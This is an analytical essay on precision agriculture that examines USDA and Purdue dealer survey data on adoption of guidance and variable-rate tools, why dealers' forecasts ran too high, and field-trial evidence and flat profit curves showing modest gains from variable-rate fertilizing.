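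At the time of that verdict, guidance was already used on nearly half of corn acres, and variable-rate use on corn rose another 15 percentage points over the next six years. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Variable rate technology adoption is on the rise* describes adoption as sluggish in the early years, when several crops were below 10 percent, and as increasing markedly over the following decade. Variable-rate use on cotton rose from 5.4 percent in 2007 to 22.7 percent in 2019. A 2005 forecast of no change in variable-rate use on corn would have been 26 points too low by 2016.

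Adoption still varies more with farm size than with crop. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* reports that 70 percent of large crop farms and 52 percent of midsize ones used autosteer in 2023. Informa Markets' *USDA*, a trade report on the same survey, puts the share at 9 percent for small farms, which USDA defines as those with less than $350,000 in yearly gross cash income. Yield monitors, yield maps and soil maps were used on 68 percent of large crop farms and 13 percent of small ones. Many small farms belong to people who have retired from farming or who sell very little, and a steering system would never pay for itself there. A forecaster who expects every farm to adopt therefore counts hundreds of thousands of farms that have no reason to.

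### Whether use is now falling

The share of farms using any precision practice appears to have fallen sharply in USDA's latest count, which is taken every two years. It was 25 percent in 2021, according to FERN's *GAO*, a news article on GAO's assessment, and 27 percent in 2023. GAO (2024) cited the 2023 figure as evidence of low use for tools that farmers could buy in the 1990s. The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service reported 22 percent for 2025. RFD-TV's *Southern Farmers Expand Online Buying, Reassess Precision Ag Tools* interpreted the drop as a sign that some producers were scaling back because their margins had shrunk.

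That may be partly true, but the two figures come from different surveys. The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership) Methodology and Quality Measures* (2025) explains that the agency collected the earlier answers in its June Area Survey and switched to a new survey, by mail, web and phone, for 2025. The response rate fell from 54.0 percent to 35.8 percent. The agency reweights the answers to account for people who don't reply, but this works only if those people resemble the ones who do.

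Other results suggest that the switch in method affected the figures. The share of farms using precision practices dropped from 31 to 12 percent in Tennessee and from 27 to 9 percent in New Jersey. It fell 12 points in Iowa but rose 4 in neighboring Minnesota. Farmers seldom remove a guidance system from a tractor, so drops this large in two years are hard to believe. Over the same period, the share of farms buying supplies online jumped from 32 to 50 percent, although the share with internet access stayed at 85 percent. The 2027 survey will allow the first fair comparison with the 22 percent figure, if the agency keeps its new method.

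Dealers give a separate view. In the Purdue survey they estimate what share of the acres in their area farmers manage with each tool. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer published these averages:

| Share of acres in the dealers' area | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance or autosteer | 60% | 76% | 77% | 74% |
| Yield monitor | not asked | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| Grid or zone soil sampling | 45% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
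| Variable-rate fertilizer | 38% | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| Variable-rate lime | 40% | 56% | 43% | 40% |
| Variable-rate seeding | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| Cloud storage of farm data | 14% | 36% | 40% | 43% |

Use of digital farming tools grew for two decades and then leveled off or fell, and several tools stopped spreading before they reached half of acres. The pattern continued in the 2026 survey round. CropLife reports that guidance, yield monitors and section control were mostly steady on more than half of acres, while precision soil testing had slipped to about half and variable-rate fertilizer and seeding were declining. Cloud storage reached half of acres for the first time.

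Only 93 dealers answered for field crops in 2025 and 96 in 2026, and they are different people each year. The estimate for guidance went from 76 to 69 to 77 percent between 2021 and 2023, which is surely noise. An 8-point fall in variable-rate fertilizer would mean little by itself, but this one is more believable because it has lasted through several rounds and because soil sampling and liming, which are part of the same service, also fell. Still, the same dealers supply all three estimates, so a pessimistic group of respondents would lower them all.

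Dealers also seem to overestimate how widely farmers use the services they sell. Their 2017 estimate for guidance, 60 percent, is close to the 58 percent of corn acres that farmers reported in 2016. But they estimated that variable-rate fertilizer was used on 38 percent of all acres, while farmers reported 28 percent of corn acres, including lime, and no more than about 15 percent for other major crops. Dealers probably think mostly of their regular customers, who buy soil tests and prescriptions, and less of farmers who shop around for the cheapest fertilizer.

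Even the dealers' higher figures fall far short of what the large forecasts assumed. Goldman Sachs assumed that farmers everywhere would use precision fertilizer by 2050. By the dealers' figures, its use peaked at about half of acres in 2021 in the part of the world best supplied with dealers, soil laboratories and large fields.

### Other countries

Governments and researchers elsewhere have run similar surveys, mostly counting farms instead of acres. With one exception, they found the same gap in adoption between automated steering and variable-rate application.

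| Survey | Guidance | Variable-rate application |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2012: grain growers with over 500 hectares | 77% | 15% |
| England, 2012: cereal farms | 46% | 31% |
| Germany, 2008: farms with over €40,000 of EU support | 37% | 8% |
| Denmark, 2017: all registered farms with cultivated land | 16% | 7% |
| Brazil, 2013: large commercial grain farms | 23% | 26% |

This table doesn't support ranking the countries, because the surveys covered different farms and used different questions. Australia's national science agency telephoned only large growers, while the Danish survey covered all registered farms with cultivated land, however small. Danish statisticians asked about centimeter-accurate GPS, while English surveyors asked about GPS in general. Danish use rose to 23 percent in 2018, a year after the figure in the table.

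England's 46 percent is a share of farms, while the 58 percent for American corn is a share of acres. Only 40 percent of US corn farms used guidance in 2016, so adoption may have been higher in England four years earlier, although the English survey left out the smallest farms.

Survey wording can change the reported adoption rate threefold. The Australian figure of 15 percent counts only growers who use computer-controlled equipment to vary their fertilizer rate. When the researchers also counted growers whose drivers change the rate by hand, the figure rose to 49 percent. Both figures are correct, but they support different conclusions about whether Australian farmers have embraced variable-rate farming.

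Brazil is the exception, with variable-rate fertilizer slightly ahead of automated steering. The soil data used to guide it were sparse, however. Only 16 percent of the 992 farmers in that telephone survey sampled soil on a grid of one hectare (2.5 acres) or finer, the usual spacing in the United States. Surveys that rely on volunteers can overstate adoption. In another Brazilian survey from about the same time, researchers emailed members of a precision agriculture network, and all 25 farmers who replied used grid sampling, whereas only 36 percent of farmers in the telephone survey took soil samples located by GPS.

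On farms without tractors, which include most small farms in poor countries, use of these tools is close to zero. Researchers have designed few that would be profitable there.

### Why steering spread and variable rates lagged

Some agricultural economists argue that guidance spread as fast as any major farm technology in history, and that complaints about slow adoption by farmers are really about variable-rate application.

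Guidance systems spread about as fast as hybrid corn, or slightly faster. They went on sale in the 1990s and passed half of US corn acres sometime between 2010 and 2016, while hybrid corn needed about twenty years. Earlier machines took longer. An American company sold the first successful gasoline tractor in 1902, but fully motorized farms became common only after rubber tires arrived in 1932. The first planter for unplowed ground came out in 1955, and it took until the late 1990s for farmers to use the method on about a quarter of US corn and soybean land.

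Saying that farmers adopted guidance "as fast as any" technology still goes too far for the United States. Genetically modified soybeans went on sale there in 1996 and covered more than half of the country's soybean acres by 1999. The claim holds up better worldwide, because most countries do not grow modified crops, largely for legal reasons, while farmers can use guidance wherever they drive tractors. But a forecaster of American adoption would have been wrong to treat the rate at which guidance spread as the maximum.

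Lowenberg-DeBoer observed in a 1997 article that a technology farmers can take or leave as a finished package tends to spread quickly if it pays and disappear if it doesn't. This explains much of the difference between the tools. Guidance became such a package, and because manufacturers build it into new machines, many farmers acquire it when they replace a tractor. In the Economic Research Service's 2023 survey, farmers' most common reasons for adopting precision tools included saving labor time, reducing fatigue, raising yields and lowering input costs. Section control, which also works without any analysis, went on sale in 2003. By 2019 farmers were using it on 41 percent of cotton acres, 45 percent of sorghum acres and 48 percent of barley acres.

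Variable-rate fertilizing is still sold in separate parts, and farmers who have paid for soil tests and a prescription must still be convinced that the result beat a uniform rate. In 2025, 36 percent of dealers agreed that precision services cost many customers more than they gain, and 32 percent agreed that customers lack confidence in the recommendations. Field trials can test whether those doubts are justified. According to FERN, the obstacles listed by GAO also include data that is difficult to analyze, poor internet service and equipment that doesn't work together.

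The 1997 warning about farm income has also proved correct. In 2013, when farm incomes were at a record, 25 percent of dealers said that pressure on farm income limits their customers' use of precision services. That share was 78 percent in 2019, fell to 37 percent in 2021, when dealers' estimates of variable-rate fertilizing peaked, and was back at 55 percent in 2025. Farmers regard a tool as optional if they drop it when money is short, and few seem to regard automatic steering that way.

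Lowenberg-DeBoer was right about variable-rate farming but too cautious about satellite positioning as a whole, though he had left room for a profitable use that nobody had yet identified, which turned out to be steering. He was also partly right to doubt that farmers would analyze their own data. By 2025 about a third of dealers pooled records among their customers and 17 percent shared them more widely, but a third of dealers also said that privacy worries kept customers from taking part.

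If this explanation is correct, it can help forecast the adoption of newer tools. A sprayer that recognizes weeds with a camera also varies the rate, but it needs no soil map, prescription or off-season analysis, so it should spread more like guidance than like variable-rate fertilizer. Dealers estimated that it was used on 2 percent of acres in 2023 and 5 percent in 2025, a difference too small to mean much with so few respondents. Its cost could still slow adoption, since even tools like this spread quickly only if they are profitable.

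## Dealers' three-year forecasts compared with what they later offered

The Purdue survey of farm-input dealers, the source of the acreage estimates above, also collects forecasts. For each of about twenty precision services, such as soil sampling, drone imagery and variable-rate seeding, dealers mark whether they offer it now, will offer it within three years, or have no plans to. The researchers add the share of dealers who offer a service to the share who plan to, and treat the total as a projection. If 40 percent offer a service and 10 percent plan to add it, the projection for three years later is 50 percent. Dealers answer the same question in later rounds, so anyone can compare the projection with the outcome.

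Dealers ought to forecast their own services accurately, because three years is a short time and they decide what to sell. They also have to predict only whether they will offer a service at all.

Dealers have been too optimistic for most of the past 25 years. Malone, Fiechter and colleagues (2026), in *Is Precision Agriculture Technology Adoption Persistently Overestimated?*, compared forecasts with outcomes for 26 technologies in 21 rounds of the dealer survey between 2000 and 2025. For most technologies, dealers expected to offer more than they later did. The errors were especially large in the early 2020s, when growth stopped or reversed. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, who run the survey, are co-authors.

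Chad Fiechter told the trade news site AgTechNavigator, in *Precision ag adoption forecasts have been wrong for 20 years*, that among variable-rate services, dealers' forecasts were most accurate for fertilizer and least accurate for lime. Dealers generally made larger errors on tools that gather information than on tools that use it. Beyond that, Fiechter saw no strong pattern.

### The forecasts for 2025

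*2022 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2022) reports the answers that 141 dealers serving field-crop farmers gave in early 2022. The 2025 round of the survey included the same 21 services. The table lists them by forecast error, from the largest overestimate to the smallest.

| Service | Offered in 2022 | Forecast for 2025 | Offered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
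| Satellite or aerial imagery | 68% | 74% | 45% |
| Drone imagery | 55% | 64% | 37% |
| Variable-rate lime | 71% | 75% | 48% |
| Profit and cost maps | 40% | 51% | 24% |
| Plant tissue sampling by grid or zone | 57% | 64% | 38% |
| Analysis of yield and other data | 75% | 78% | 53% |
| Soil sampling by grid or zone | 84% | 85% | 62% |
| Leaf-greenness sensors | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Variable-rate seeding prescriptions | 66% | 73% | 52% |
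| Maps of soil electrical conductivity | 30% | 45% | 24% |
| Variable-rate irrigation prescriptions | 24% | 34% | 14% |
| Sales of equipment that transmits machine data | 23% | 30% | 10% |
| Sales of precision planter equipment | 26% | 32% | 13% |
| Electronic records for tracing crops | 42% | 52% | 33% |
| Other vehicle-mounted soil sensors | 16% | 29% | 12% |
| Variable-rate pesticide | 34% | 57% | 40% |
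| Sensor networks | 17% | 27% | 11% |
| Seed, fertilizer or pesticide applied by drone | 23% | 42% | 27% |
| Robotic scouting | 6% | 21% | 8% |
| Robotic weeding | 3% | 17% | 4% |
| Variable-rate fertilizer | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| Average | 41% | 51% | 31% |

Dealers overestimated every service, by an average of 20 percentage points. They expected the average share to rise by 10 points, but it fell by 10, to 0.6 times the forecast.

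A forecast that every share would stay the same would have been closer than the dealers' forecasts on all 21 services. Its average error would still have been large, at 11 points, because most shares fell steeply. Only four rose, those for robotic weeding, robotic scouting, drone application and variable-rate pesticide, and each rose by less than half the increase dealers had planned.

Measuring forecast errors in percentage points makes the misses on rare services look small. In 2022, 14 percent of dealers planned to add robotic weeding, but the share offering it rose from 3 to 4 percent over the next three years. The forecast for leaf-greenness sensors, which estimate from a plant's color how much nitrogen it needs, was nearly three times too high. According to Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, these sensors disappoint because a crop may already have lost yield by the time its leaves show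 a shortage, and because many farmers won't rely on fertilizing in mid-season, when wet fields could delay the work.

Both of Fiechter's observations hold for this round. The forecasts were off by 9 points for variable-rate fertilizer and 27 for lime. They were off by an average of 22 points for the ten services that collect or analyze field information, and 17 for the seven that apply inputs or remove weeds.

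### A round that dealers got nearly right

Dealers' 2017 forecasts for 2020 were much more accurate. *2017 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson, Lowenberg-DeBoer and Bradford, 2017) published the forecasts, and the yearly series in *2023 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2023) gives the outcomes for ten of the services. On average across the ten, 50 percent of dealers offered a given service in 2017. They forecast that 62 percent would offer it in 2020, and 58 percent did.

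The gap is small partly because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Dealers underestimated four services that most of them already sold: soil sampling (85 percent forecast, 92 actual), variable-rate fertilizer (84 and 89), lime (70 and 80) and seeding (66 and 69). They overestimated greenness sensors (32 and 13), variable-rate pesticide (42 and 27), soil conductivity maps (45 and 31) and drone imagery (59 and 46). Ignoring direction, the typical error was about 9 percentage points, the same as if they had forecast no change. The ten services compared may also make dealers look more accurate than they were, because the series leaves out profit maps, which 22 percent had planned to add.

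In 2017, dealers also forecast what share of the land in their area farmers would manage with each tool, and these forecasts were more consistently too high. For the 14 tools that dealers estimated again in 2020, the average share was 20 percent of acres in 2017. Dealers expected it to reach 34 percent but reported 28 percent in 2020, so use grew about three fifths as much as forecast. Their forecasts were too high for 13 of the 14 tools. Assuming no growth would still have been less accurate.

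### Two services over four rounds

Dealers have expected to add variable-rate pesticide application more persistently than any other service. They correctly expected drone imagery to grow for several years but did not foresee that the growth would stop. The figures come from the survey rounds already described and two others, which Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer reported in *2019 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (2020) and *2020 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (2020).

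| Forecast made in, and for | Pesticide: offered at the time | Pesticide: forecast | Pesticide: outcome | Drone imagery: offered at the time | Drone imagery: forecast | Drone imagery: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, for 2020 | 17% | 42% | 27% | 32% | 59% | 46% |
| 2019, for 2022 | 20% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 64% | 55% |
| 2020, for 2023 | 27% | 47% | 30% | 46% | 65% | 57% |
| 2022, for 2025 | 34% | 57% | 40% | 55% | 64% | 37% |

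Dealers' forecasts for pesticide were 15 to 17 percentage points too high in all four rounds. The share offering the service grew, but by so much less than planned that a no-change forecast would have been closer every time. In 2019, for instance, 20 percent offered the service and another 30 percent said they would by 2022, but only 34 percent offered it in 2022.

The obstacle was largely technical. A fertilizer prescription can use a soil test that stays useful for years, but weeds, insects and diseases move around a field during a season. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer write that measuring the factors that should determine the application rate has proved harder than people anticipated.

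The share of dealers offering drone imagery grew until 2023. The dealers' first three forecasts were 8 to 13 points too high, which was closer than a forecast of no change, which would have been 11 to 17 points too low. The share then fell 20 points in two years. Adding planned growth to the current level works tolerably while a service is growing but fails badly when growth ends.

Dealers' forecast for drone application looks right if the count includes dealers who hire another company to do the flying. In 2023, 32 percent of dealers offered to apply seed, fertilizer or pesticide by drone and another 22 percent planned to, which implied 54 percent by 2026. CropLife (2026) reports that half now offer it by that broad count. But the share by the same count was already 52 percent in 2024, when only 35 percent marked drone application in the ordinary list of services they offered. For other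 services, early 2026 results are again below the forecasts. Dealers had forecast 87 percent for variable-rate fertilizer and 69 percent for seeding prescriptions, and CropLife reports 78 and 62.

### Whether the rounds are comparable

The survey does not follow the same dealers over time, and fewer dealers respond than before. Whipker and Erickson's *2011 Precision Agriculture Services Dealership Survey Results* had 244 usable questionnaires, compared with 141 in the 2022 survey and 93 in 2025. Even if the 2022 and 2025 samples were perfectly random, chance could move a share near 50 percent by about 13 points between them, so a forecast's miss on a single service may be partly noise. For example, the share of dealers offering seeding prescriptions rose from 52 percent in 2025 to 62 percent in 2026, which suggests that the 2025 figure was too low.

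A bigger concern is that the 2025 respondents may have differed from the earlier ones in a way that lowered every share. In 2022, 74 percent of respondents were in the Midwest. In 2025, 42 percent said they were, but another 32 percent gave no location. Among those who gave one, 62 percent were in the Midwest. Midwestern dealers probably sell more soil sampling and variable-rate fertilizing than others do, so having a smaller proportion of them in the sample could explain some of the fall.

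The change in regional mix cannot explain most of the decline, which began before the mix changed. The average for the 21 services was 41 percent in 2022, 39 in 2023, 35 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Midwestern dealers made up about three quarters of respondents in each of the first three years, and two thirds of the decline had happened by 2024. Even compared with the 2024 average, the 2022 forecast was almost 17 points too high.

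In 2024 the researchers changed how they count variable-rate fertilizer and pesticide services, which makes the dealers' forecasts look more accurate. Only 58 percent of dealers spread fertilizer for customers that year, although the share doing any custom application had never been below 78 percent in earlier surveys. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2024), in *2024 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey*, say they can only speculate about why. If the 58 percent share also held in 2025, about 49 percent of all dealers offered variable-rate fertilizer that year, and the forecast missed by 44 points instead of 9. Without variable-rate fertilizer and pesticide, the averages are 39 percent offered in 2022, 49 percent forecast for 2025 and 28 percent offered in 2025, so the overall result hardly changes.

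### Why dealers expected too much

Part of the error comes from the form, which lets dealers report that they will start offering a service but not that they will stop. A dealer who plans to give up drone imagery next year can only mark it as offered now, so the projection can never fall below the present level. This mattered little in 2017, when at most 4 percent of dealers reported having dropped any given service, but it mattered a great deal in 2022. About half of the 20-point miss was a decline that no combination of answers could have predicted. The other half came from planned additions, which dealers either failed to make or which were outweighed by other dealers dropping the service.

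Fiechter suggests that some of the decline may have come from farms growing large enough to buy their own equipment and stop hiring dealers, rather than from a loss of interest in the technology. Dealers' estimates of farmers' use fit this explanation for some tools. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of dealers selling precision planter equipment halved, while farmers' estimated use of planter row shutoffs held steady at just over half of acres. The explanation doesn't fit drone imagery, whose estimated use also halved, from 17 to 8 percent of acres.

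Some dealers probably dropped services that lost money. In 2024, half of those selling greenness sensors and 36 percent of those selling drone imagery did not break even. But the share offering soil sampling also fell, from 84 to 62 percent over the three years, even though 64 percent made a profit on it. Weak farm income, which dealers cited more often in 2025 than in 2021, may explain part of that decline. It is not a full explanation, because dealers complained about farm income most in 2019, and most of the main services became more common among dealers the next year.

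None of this explains why dealers keep planning to add services that they then don't offer. Malone and colleagues point out that industry planners often extend early adoption trends into the future. That fits the 2022 forecasts, which followed a decade of growth, and the forecasts for drone imagery. It does not fit the 2017 forecast for variable-rate pesticide, when a quarter of dealers said they would add the service even though the share offering it had just dropped from 27 to 17 percent. Dealers also kept planning additions after the general trend turned down. Their plans would have raised the share offering the average service by 10 points in the 2022 round and by 8, 9 and 7 points in the next three, while that share was falling.

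Fiechter blames industry narratives, and told AgTechNavigator that even people who serve farmers often don't know how a new technology will solve a problem. Those narratives could well explain the plans for drones and robots. They are a weaker explanation for the plans for soil conductivity maps and greenness sensors, which had been on sale for about two decades. In 2022, 15 percent of dealers planned to add the maps and 17 percent the sensors. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer suggested at the time that dealers were responding to higher fertilizer prices. If so, these plans were a reaction to real conditions that later changed.

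A simpler possibility is that dealers could report a plan without committing to it. In 2017, more than a quarter of dealers planned to add drone imagery by 2020, and almost as many planned to add variable-rate pesticide. Yet 42 percent planned to spend $10,000 or less on precision technology that year, including 13 percent who planned to spend nothing. These answers are compatible, because the spending plans covered one year and the service plans covered three, but the small budgets suggest that the service plans were more wishes than commitments.

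Revenue forecasts have sometimes been too low. Precision Farming Dealer's *Dealers Remain Positive on Precision Revenue Growth for 2021* (2021) covers farm equipment dealers, whom the Purdue survey excludes. About 46 percent of them had forecast that their precision revenue would grow by at least 2 percent in 2020, and 81.5 percent achieved it. This is one year of data on a different kind of dealer, but it suggests that sellers of precision farming are not always too optimistic. In the 2026 Purdue survey, nearly half of input dealers said that their precision revenue had risen over the past three years, even though they were offering fewer of the older services.

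Better survey design could separate these explanations. Questioning the same dealers twice would show whether those who planned to add a service failed to do so, or added it while others dropped it. Including a box for services a dealer expects to stop selling would show how much of the error comes from leaving that option off the form. Asking whether a dealer has already budgeted for the equipment would test whether forecasts are wrong because making them commits dealers to nothing. If so, dealers who have set money aside should be much more accurate than the rest.

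Dealers' forecasts for sprayers that recognize weeds with a camera resemble their forecast for variable-rate pesticide. In 2023, 5 percent offered these sprayers and another 22 percent planned to add them, which implied 27 percent by 2026. In 2025, only 4 percent offered them and another 19 percent planned to by 2028, for a total of 23 percent. The sprayers need no prescription, so they may spread faster than variable-rate pesticide did. But 44 percent of the dealers who sold the service in 2024 were losing money on it, so the 2028 forecast is probably too high.

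## What field trials measured

Field trials are the direct way to check dealers' doubts about whether precision services pay. Researchers grow the same crop side by side, with and without the tool, and compare harvests and costs. Agronomists and economists have run trials of variable-rate fertilizer since the early 1990s.

In October 1994, Jess Lowenberg-DeBoer told Purdue News that a farmer would "have to work very hard" to make money with the precision tools then on sale, but that the tools should be close to economical within two to three years.

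### How a trial works

*Site-specific Versus Whole-field Fertility and Lime Management in Michigan Soybeans and Corn* (Swinton, Jones and colleagues, 2002) describes a trial on two working farms from 1998 to 2001. Each farmer provided two 40-acre fields and alternated corn and soybeans on them. The researchers laid out pairs of strips about 60 feet wide and 500 to 800 feet long, and randomly chose one strip in each pair to get variable rates. Without randomization, one treatment might have ended up on better soil, and the difference could have been mistaken for an effect of the tool.

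The researchers sampled the soil every 200 feet and worked out how much phosphorus, potassium and lime each spot needed. The spreader applied those rates on the variable-rate strips and the rate that suited the field's average soil test on the uniform strips. The comparison is demanding because many farmers spread a uniform rate without testing so closely. The farmers managed everything else as usual, including nitrogen, and the researchers compared yields using the combine's yield monitor.

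Profit in such a trial is the value of the crop minus the costs that differ between treatments. In this trial, those costs were fertilizer, lime, spreading, and an extra $3.50 an acre for soil sampling and mapping. Because a soil map lasts several years, the researchers amortized that $3.50 over a four-year cycle at 10 percent interest, which came to $1.10 an acre a year. They used one year's prices throughout so that a rise in the corn price would not be counted as a benefit of the spreader.

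After four years, Swinton and colleagues found that varying the rates did not raise yields but significantly raised costs, so it did not increase profit. Neither yields nor soil tests were more even across the variable-rate strips.

Four fields on two farms are a small sample, and trials of this kind rarely detect small gains reliably. With corn at $4 a bushel, a benefit of $3 an acre equals less than one bushel an acre, and many things besides fertilizer can change a strip's yield by that much. In Michigan, the lime spreader missed some plots, a herbicide injured part of one crop, and early snow stopped one harvest halfway through for a month. The statistical analysis accounted for some of these problems. The result is much stronger evidence against a large benefit on those farms than against a small one.

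### What the early reviews counted

Most of the early evidence was more favorable than the Michigan trial. Lambert and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2000), in *Precision Agriculture Profitability Review*, collected 108 studies that reported economic results for precision tools. Their summary gives the share that found a benefit as 63 percent, but their main text gives 69 percent, which roughly matches their tallies by technology. Soil Teq, a company in the variable-rate business, paid for the review, though the reviewers took full responsibility for its contents.

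The reviewers accepted each study's profit result without recalculating it, and many of those results left out costs. *Adoption, Profitability, and Making Better Use of Precision Farming Data* (Griffin, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2004) later extended the collection to 234 studies. Of the 210 that reported a gain or a loss, 68 percent found a benefit. The table shows the share of studies in each collection that dealt with each kind of cost.

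| Cost | 108 studies (2000) | 234 studies (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer, seed and other farm inputs | 90% | 71% |
| The precision technology itself | 81% | 62% |
| Information, such as soil tests and data handling | 44% | 34% |
| Labor, training and learning | 31% | 21% |
| Equipment | 29% | 25% |

These shares overstate how many studies subtracted costs, because some studies mention a cost without subtracting it. In the 2000 review, such studies make up 19 of the 44 percentage points for information. The accounting also got worse as the literature grew. If the reviewers counted the same way both times, fewer than half of the 126 added studies included the cost of the technology.

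Leaving out costs can greatly change the size of a result. Griffin and colleagues list ten studies of farming with satellite or aerial images. Three reported gains between $27 and $150 an acre, apparently without subtracting any costs for the images, their analysis or the variable-rate work that followed. Results in the other seven ranged from a loss of about $15 to a gain of $13, and three of the four gains were under $2.

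Many of the studies also involved no harvest. In the 2000 review, 51 of the 108 estimated yields with a computer model of crop growth or an equation relating yield to inputs, and another 14 gave no method. Crop-growth models tend to overstate the benefits of precision tools because they assume that factors they leave out, such as disease or poor drainage, don't limit yield. Three quarters of the studies that used these models reported a benefit, compared with two thirds of the 43 field trials and 60 percent of the studies that used equations. Taken together, the studies that used models or equations were about as favorable as the trials. The physical evidence was thin, since only about 29 of the 108 studies were field trials that found a benefit.

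A better test is to apply the same costs to every study, as Swinton and Lowenberg-DeBoer did in 1998 with nine university studies of variable-rate fertilizer. Swinton and colleagues report that the benefits failed to cover the added costs in half of the corn and soybean experiments and all of the wheat and barley experiments. Sugar beets were the exception, and in the 2000 review, varying nitrogen on them brought $74 an acre, or $48.25 after costs.

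Results from farmers' own trials were consistent with the reworked figures. *Average Returns and Risk Characteristics of Site Specific P and K Management* (Lowenberg-DeBoer and Aghib, 1999) analyzed trials that farmers ran from 1993 to 1995 with a supply cooperative in Waterloo, Indiana. Varying phosphorus and potassium rates did not reliably raise net returns on corn, soybeans or wheat, whether the rates were mapped by three-acre grid or by soil type.

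The 1994 forecast therefore did not come true on time, at least for the main grain crops. *Economics of Precision Farming* (Alley, April 1997) summarized the analysis of Lowenberg-DeBoer, who by then called precision farming an infant technology whose main benefits lay in the future. In *Precision Agriculture Profitability* (2001), Lowenberg-DeBoer wrote that precision farming had "proven its value for only a few uses". One was variable-rate lime, worth about $3 an acre a year in Indiana.

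### The flat profit curve

There is a mathematical reason why gains from fine-tuning fertilizer are often small. Suppose that corn yield in bushels per acre follows

yield = a + bN − cN²,

where N is pounds of nitrogen per acre. Each extra pound adds less grain than the one before, and c sets how quickly the extra grain dwindles. If corn sells for p dollars a bushel and nitrogen costs w dollars a pound, profit is p(a + bN − cN²) − wN. It peaks at the rate N* where the last pound of nitrogen just pays for itself, p(b − 2cN*) = w. Now put the rate off by d pounds in either direction. Substituting N* + d into the profit formula gives

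profit at N* + d = profit at N* + [p(b − 2cN*) − w]d − pcd².

The bracket is zero, because that is how N* was defined. All that remains of the mistake is pcd².

With c = 0.002 and corn at $4 a bushel, the loss is 0.008d² dollars an acre. The table shows this loss with nitrogen at 50 cents a pound.

| Nitrogen, compared with the best rate | Change in yield | Value of that grain | Change in nitrogen bill | Profit per acre |
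|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lb too little | −8.2 bushels | −$32.80 | −$20 | −$12.80 |
| 20 lb too little | −3.3 bushels | −$13.20 | −$10 | −$3.20 |
| 20 lb too much | +1.7 bushels | +$6.80 | +$10 | −$3.20 |
| 40 lb too much | +1.8 bushels | +$7.20 | +$20 | −$12.80 |

A farmer who applies 20 pounds too little fertilizer loses $13 of corn but saves $10. The two nearly cancel, so the profit curve is almost flat around its peak.

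In a hypothetical field where half the acres do best at 130 pounds and half at 170, a farmer who spreads 150 pounds everywhere is 20 pounds off on every acre and loses $3.20 an acre. A variable-rate spreader with a perfect prescription map could recover at most that $3.20. If the map assigns the wrong rate to a quarter of the acres, those acres are 40 pounds off and lose $12.80 each, which averages $3.20 over the whole field. The farmer then earns the same as with the uniform rate, before counting the cost of the map.

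Information costs vary a great deal. In the Michigan trial, the extra sampling and mapping cost $1.10 an acre a year. A perfect map would recover that cost if the best nitrogen rates typically differed from the field's average by about 12 pounds an acre. One study in the 2000 review put the fee for grid sampling, soil tests and variable-rate spreading at $25.57 an acre. By the same formula, recovering that fee from nitrogen alone would require typical differences of about 57 pounds an acre.

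Real profit curves are also flat near their peak. In *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2006), the economist David Pannell shows the returns to liming acid soil in one part of the Western Australian wheatbelt. Applying some lime was far better than applying none. The best rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate between 1.8 and 4.3 tonnes brought in at least 95 percent of the maximum. In *Flat Earth Economics* (2006), Pannell concludes that information used to refine such decisions is often worth little.

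Gandorfer and Meyer-Aurich reached the same conclusion in a 2017 review, explaining that site-specific fertilizing often brings farmers no considerable gain because profit curves are flat. These results are very hard to reconcile with the 18 percent increase in crop yields that Goldman Sachs's analysts expected from precise fertilizing. In the example, even a farmer who applied 40 pounds too little on every acre would gain only about 8 bushels per acre from a perfect correction, or about 5 percent on a yield of 165.

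### Where precision can pay

The formula also implies that varying the rate should be worthwhile in very uneven fields and for high-priced crops. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an acre that is 60 pounds off loses $28.80, nine times as much as one that is 20 pounds off, and very uneven fields have many acres that far off. The loss also grows with the price of the crop, which helps explain the results for sugar beets.

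Pannell told Grain Central's *Weighing up the economics of nitrogen fertiliser* (2018) that where buyers pay more for high-protein wheat, applying too little nitrogen can cost a farmer more than the simple curve shows. This happens if a fairly low rate is enough to earn the premium. If it takes a high rate, the premium can make the curve even flatter. Gandorfer and Meyer-Aurich also thought precision tools had better prospects where they raise the price of the crop, for instance by harvesting good and ordinary grain separately, but they found no trials that confirmed this.

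Supporters of precision farming have long argued that most trials test it unfairly, because they vary only one nutrient and charge the whole cost of the soil map to it. Varying several inputs spreads that cost, and the inputs may help one another. The best evidence comes from Greg Sauder's farm near Trimont, Illinois, where trials from 1995 to 1997 varied nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and the number of corn plants together. Corn yields rose by 15 bushels an acre and net returns by about $18, according to Lowenberg-DeBoer. But Sauder had already run experiments to find the best nitrogen rates and plant populations for his soils, which few farmers do, and Lowenberg-DeBoer cautioned that one farm can't show how common such profits would be. The Michigan researchers tested the same idea with phosphorus, potassium and lime and found no benefit.

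Sauder's preparation matters because the early prescriptions rested on poor rules, and an accurate spreader following a poor rule still applies the wrong amount. Many agronomists assumed that the best nitrogen rate rises in step with a soil's yield potential, so a yield map could be converted directly into a fertilizer map. Later research found no scientific basis for this. The official recommendations used in other trials were compromises meant to be acceptable across several states and were not designed for a two-acre patch.

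### Experiments that cover the whole field

The Data-Intensive Farm Management project, an American research program that has spread to other countries, tries to replace those general rules with measurements from each farm. Researchers load a trial plan into the farmer's own equipment, which randomly varies the seed or fertilizer rate from plot to plot across the whole field. The yield monitor records each plot's yield. With hundreds of observations from one field, the researchers can estimate a separate profit curve for each soil type.

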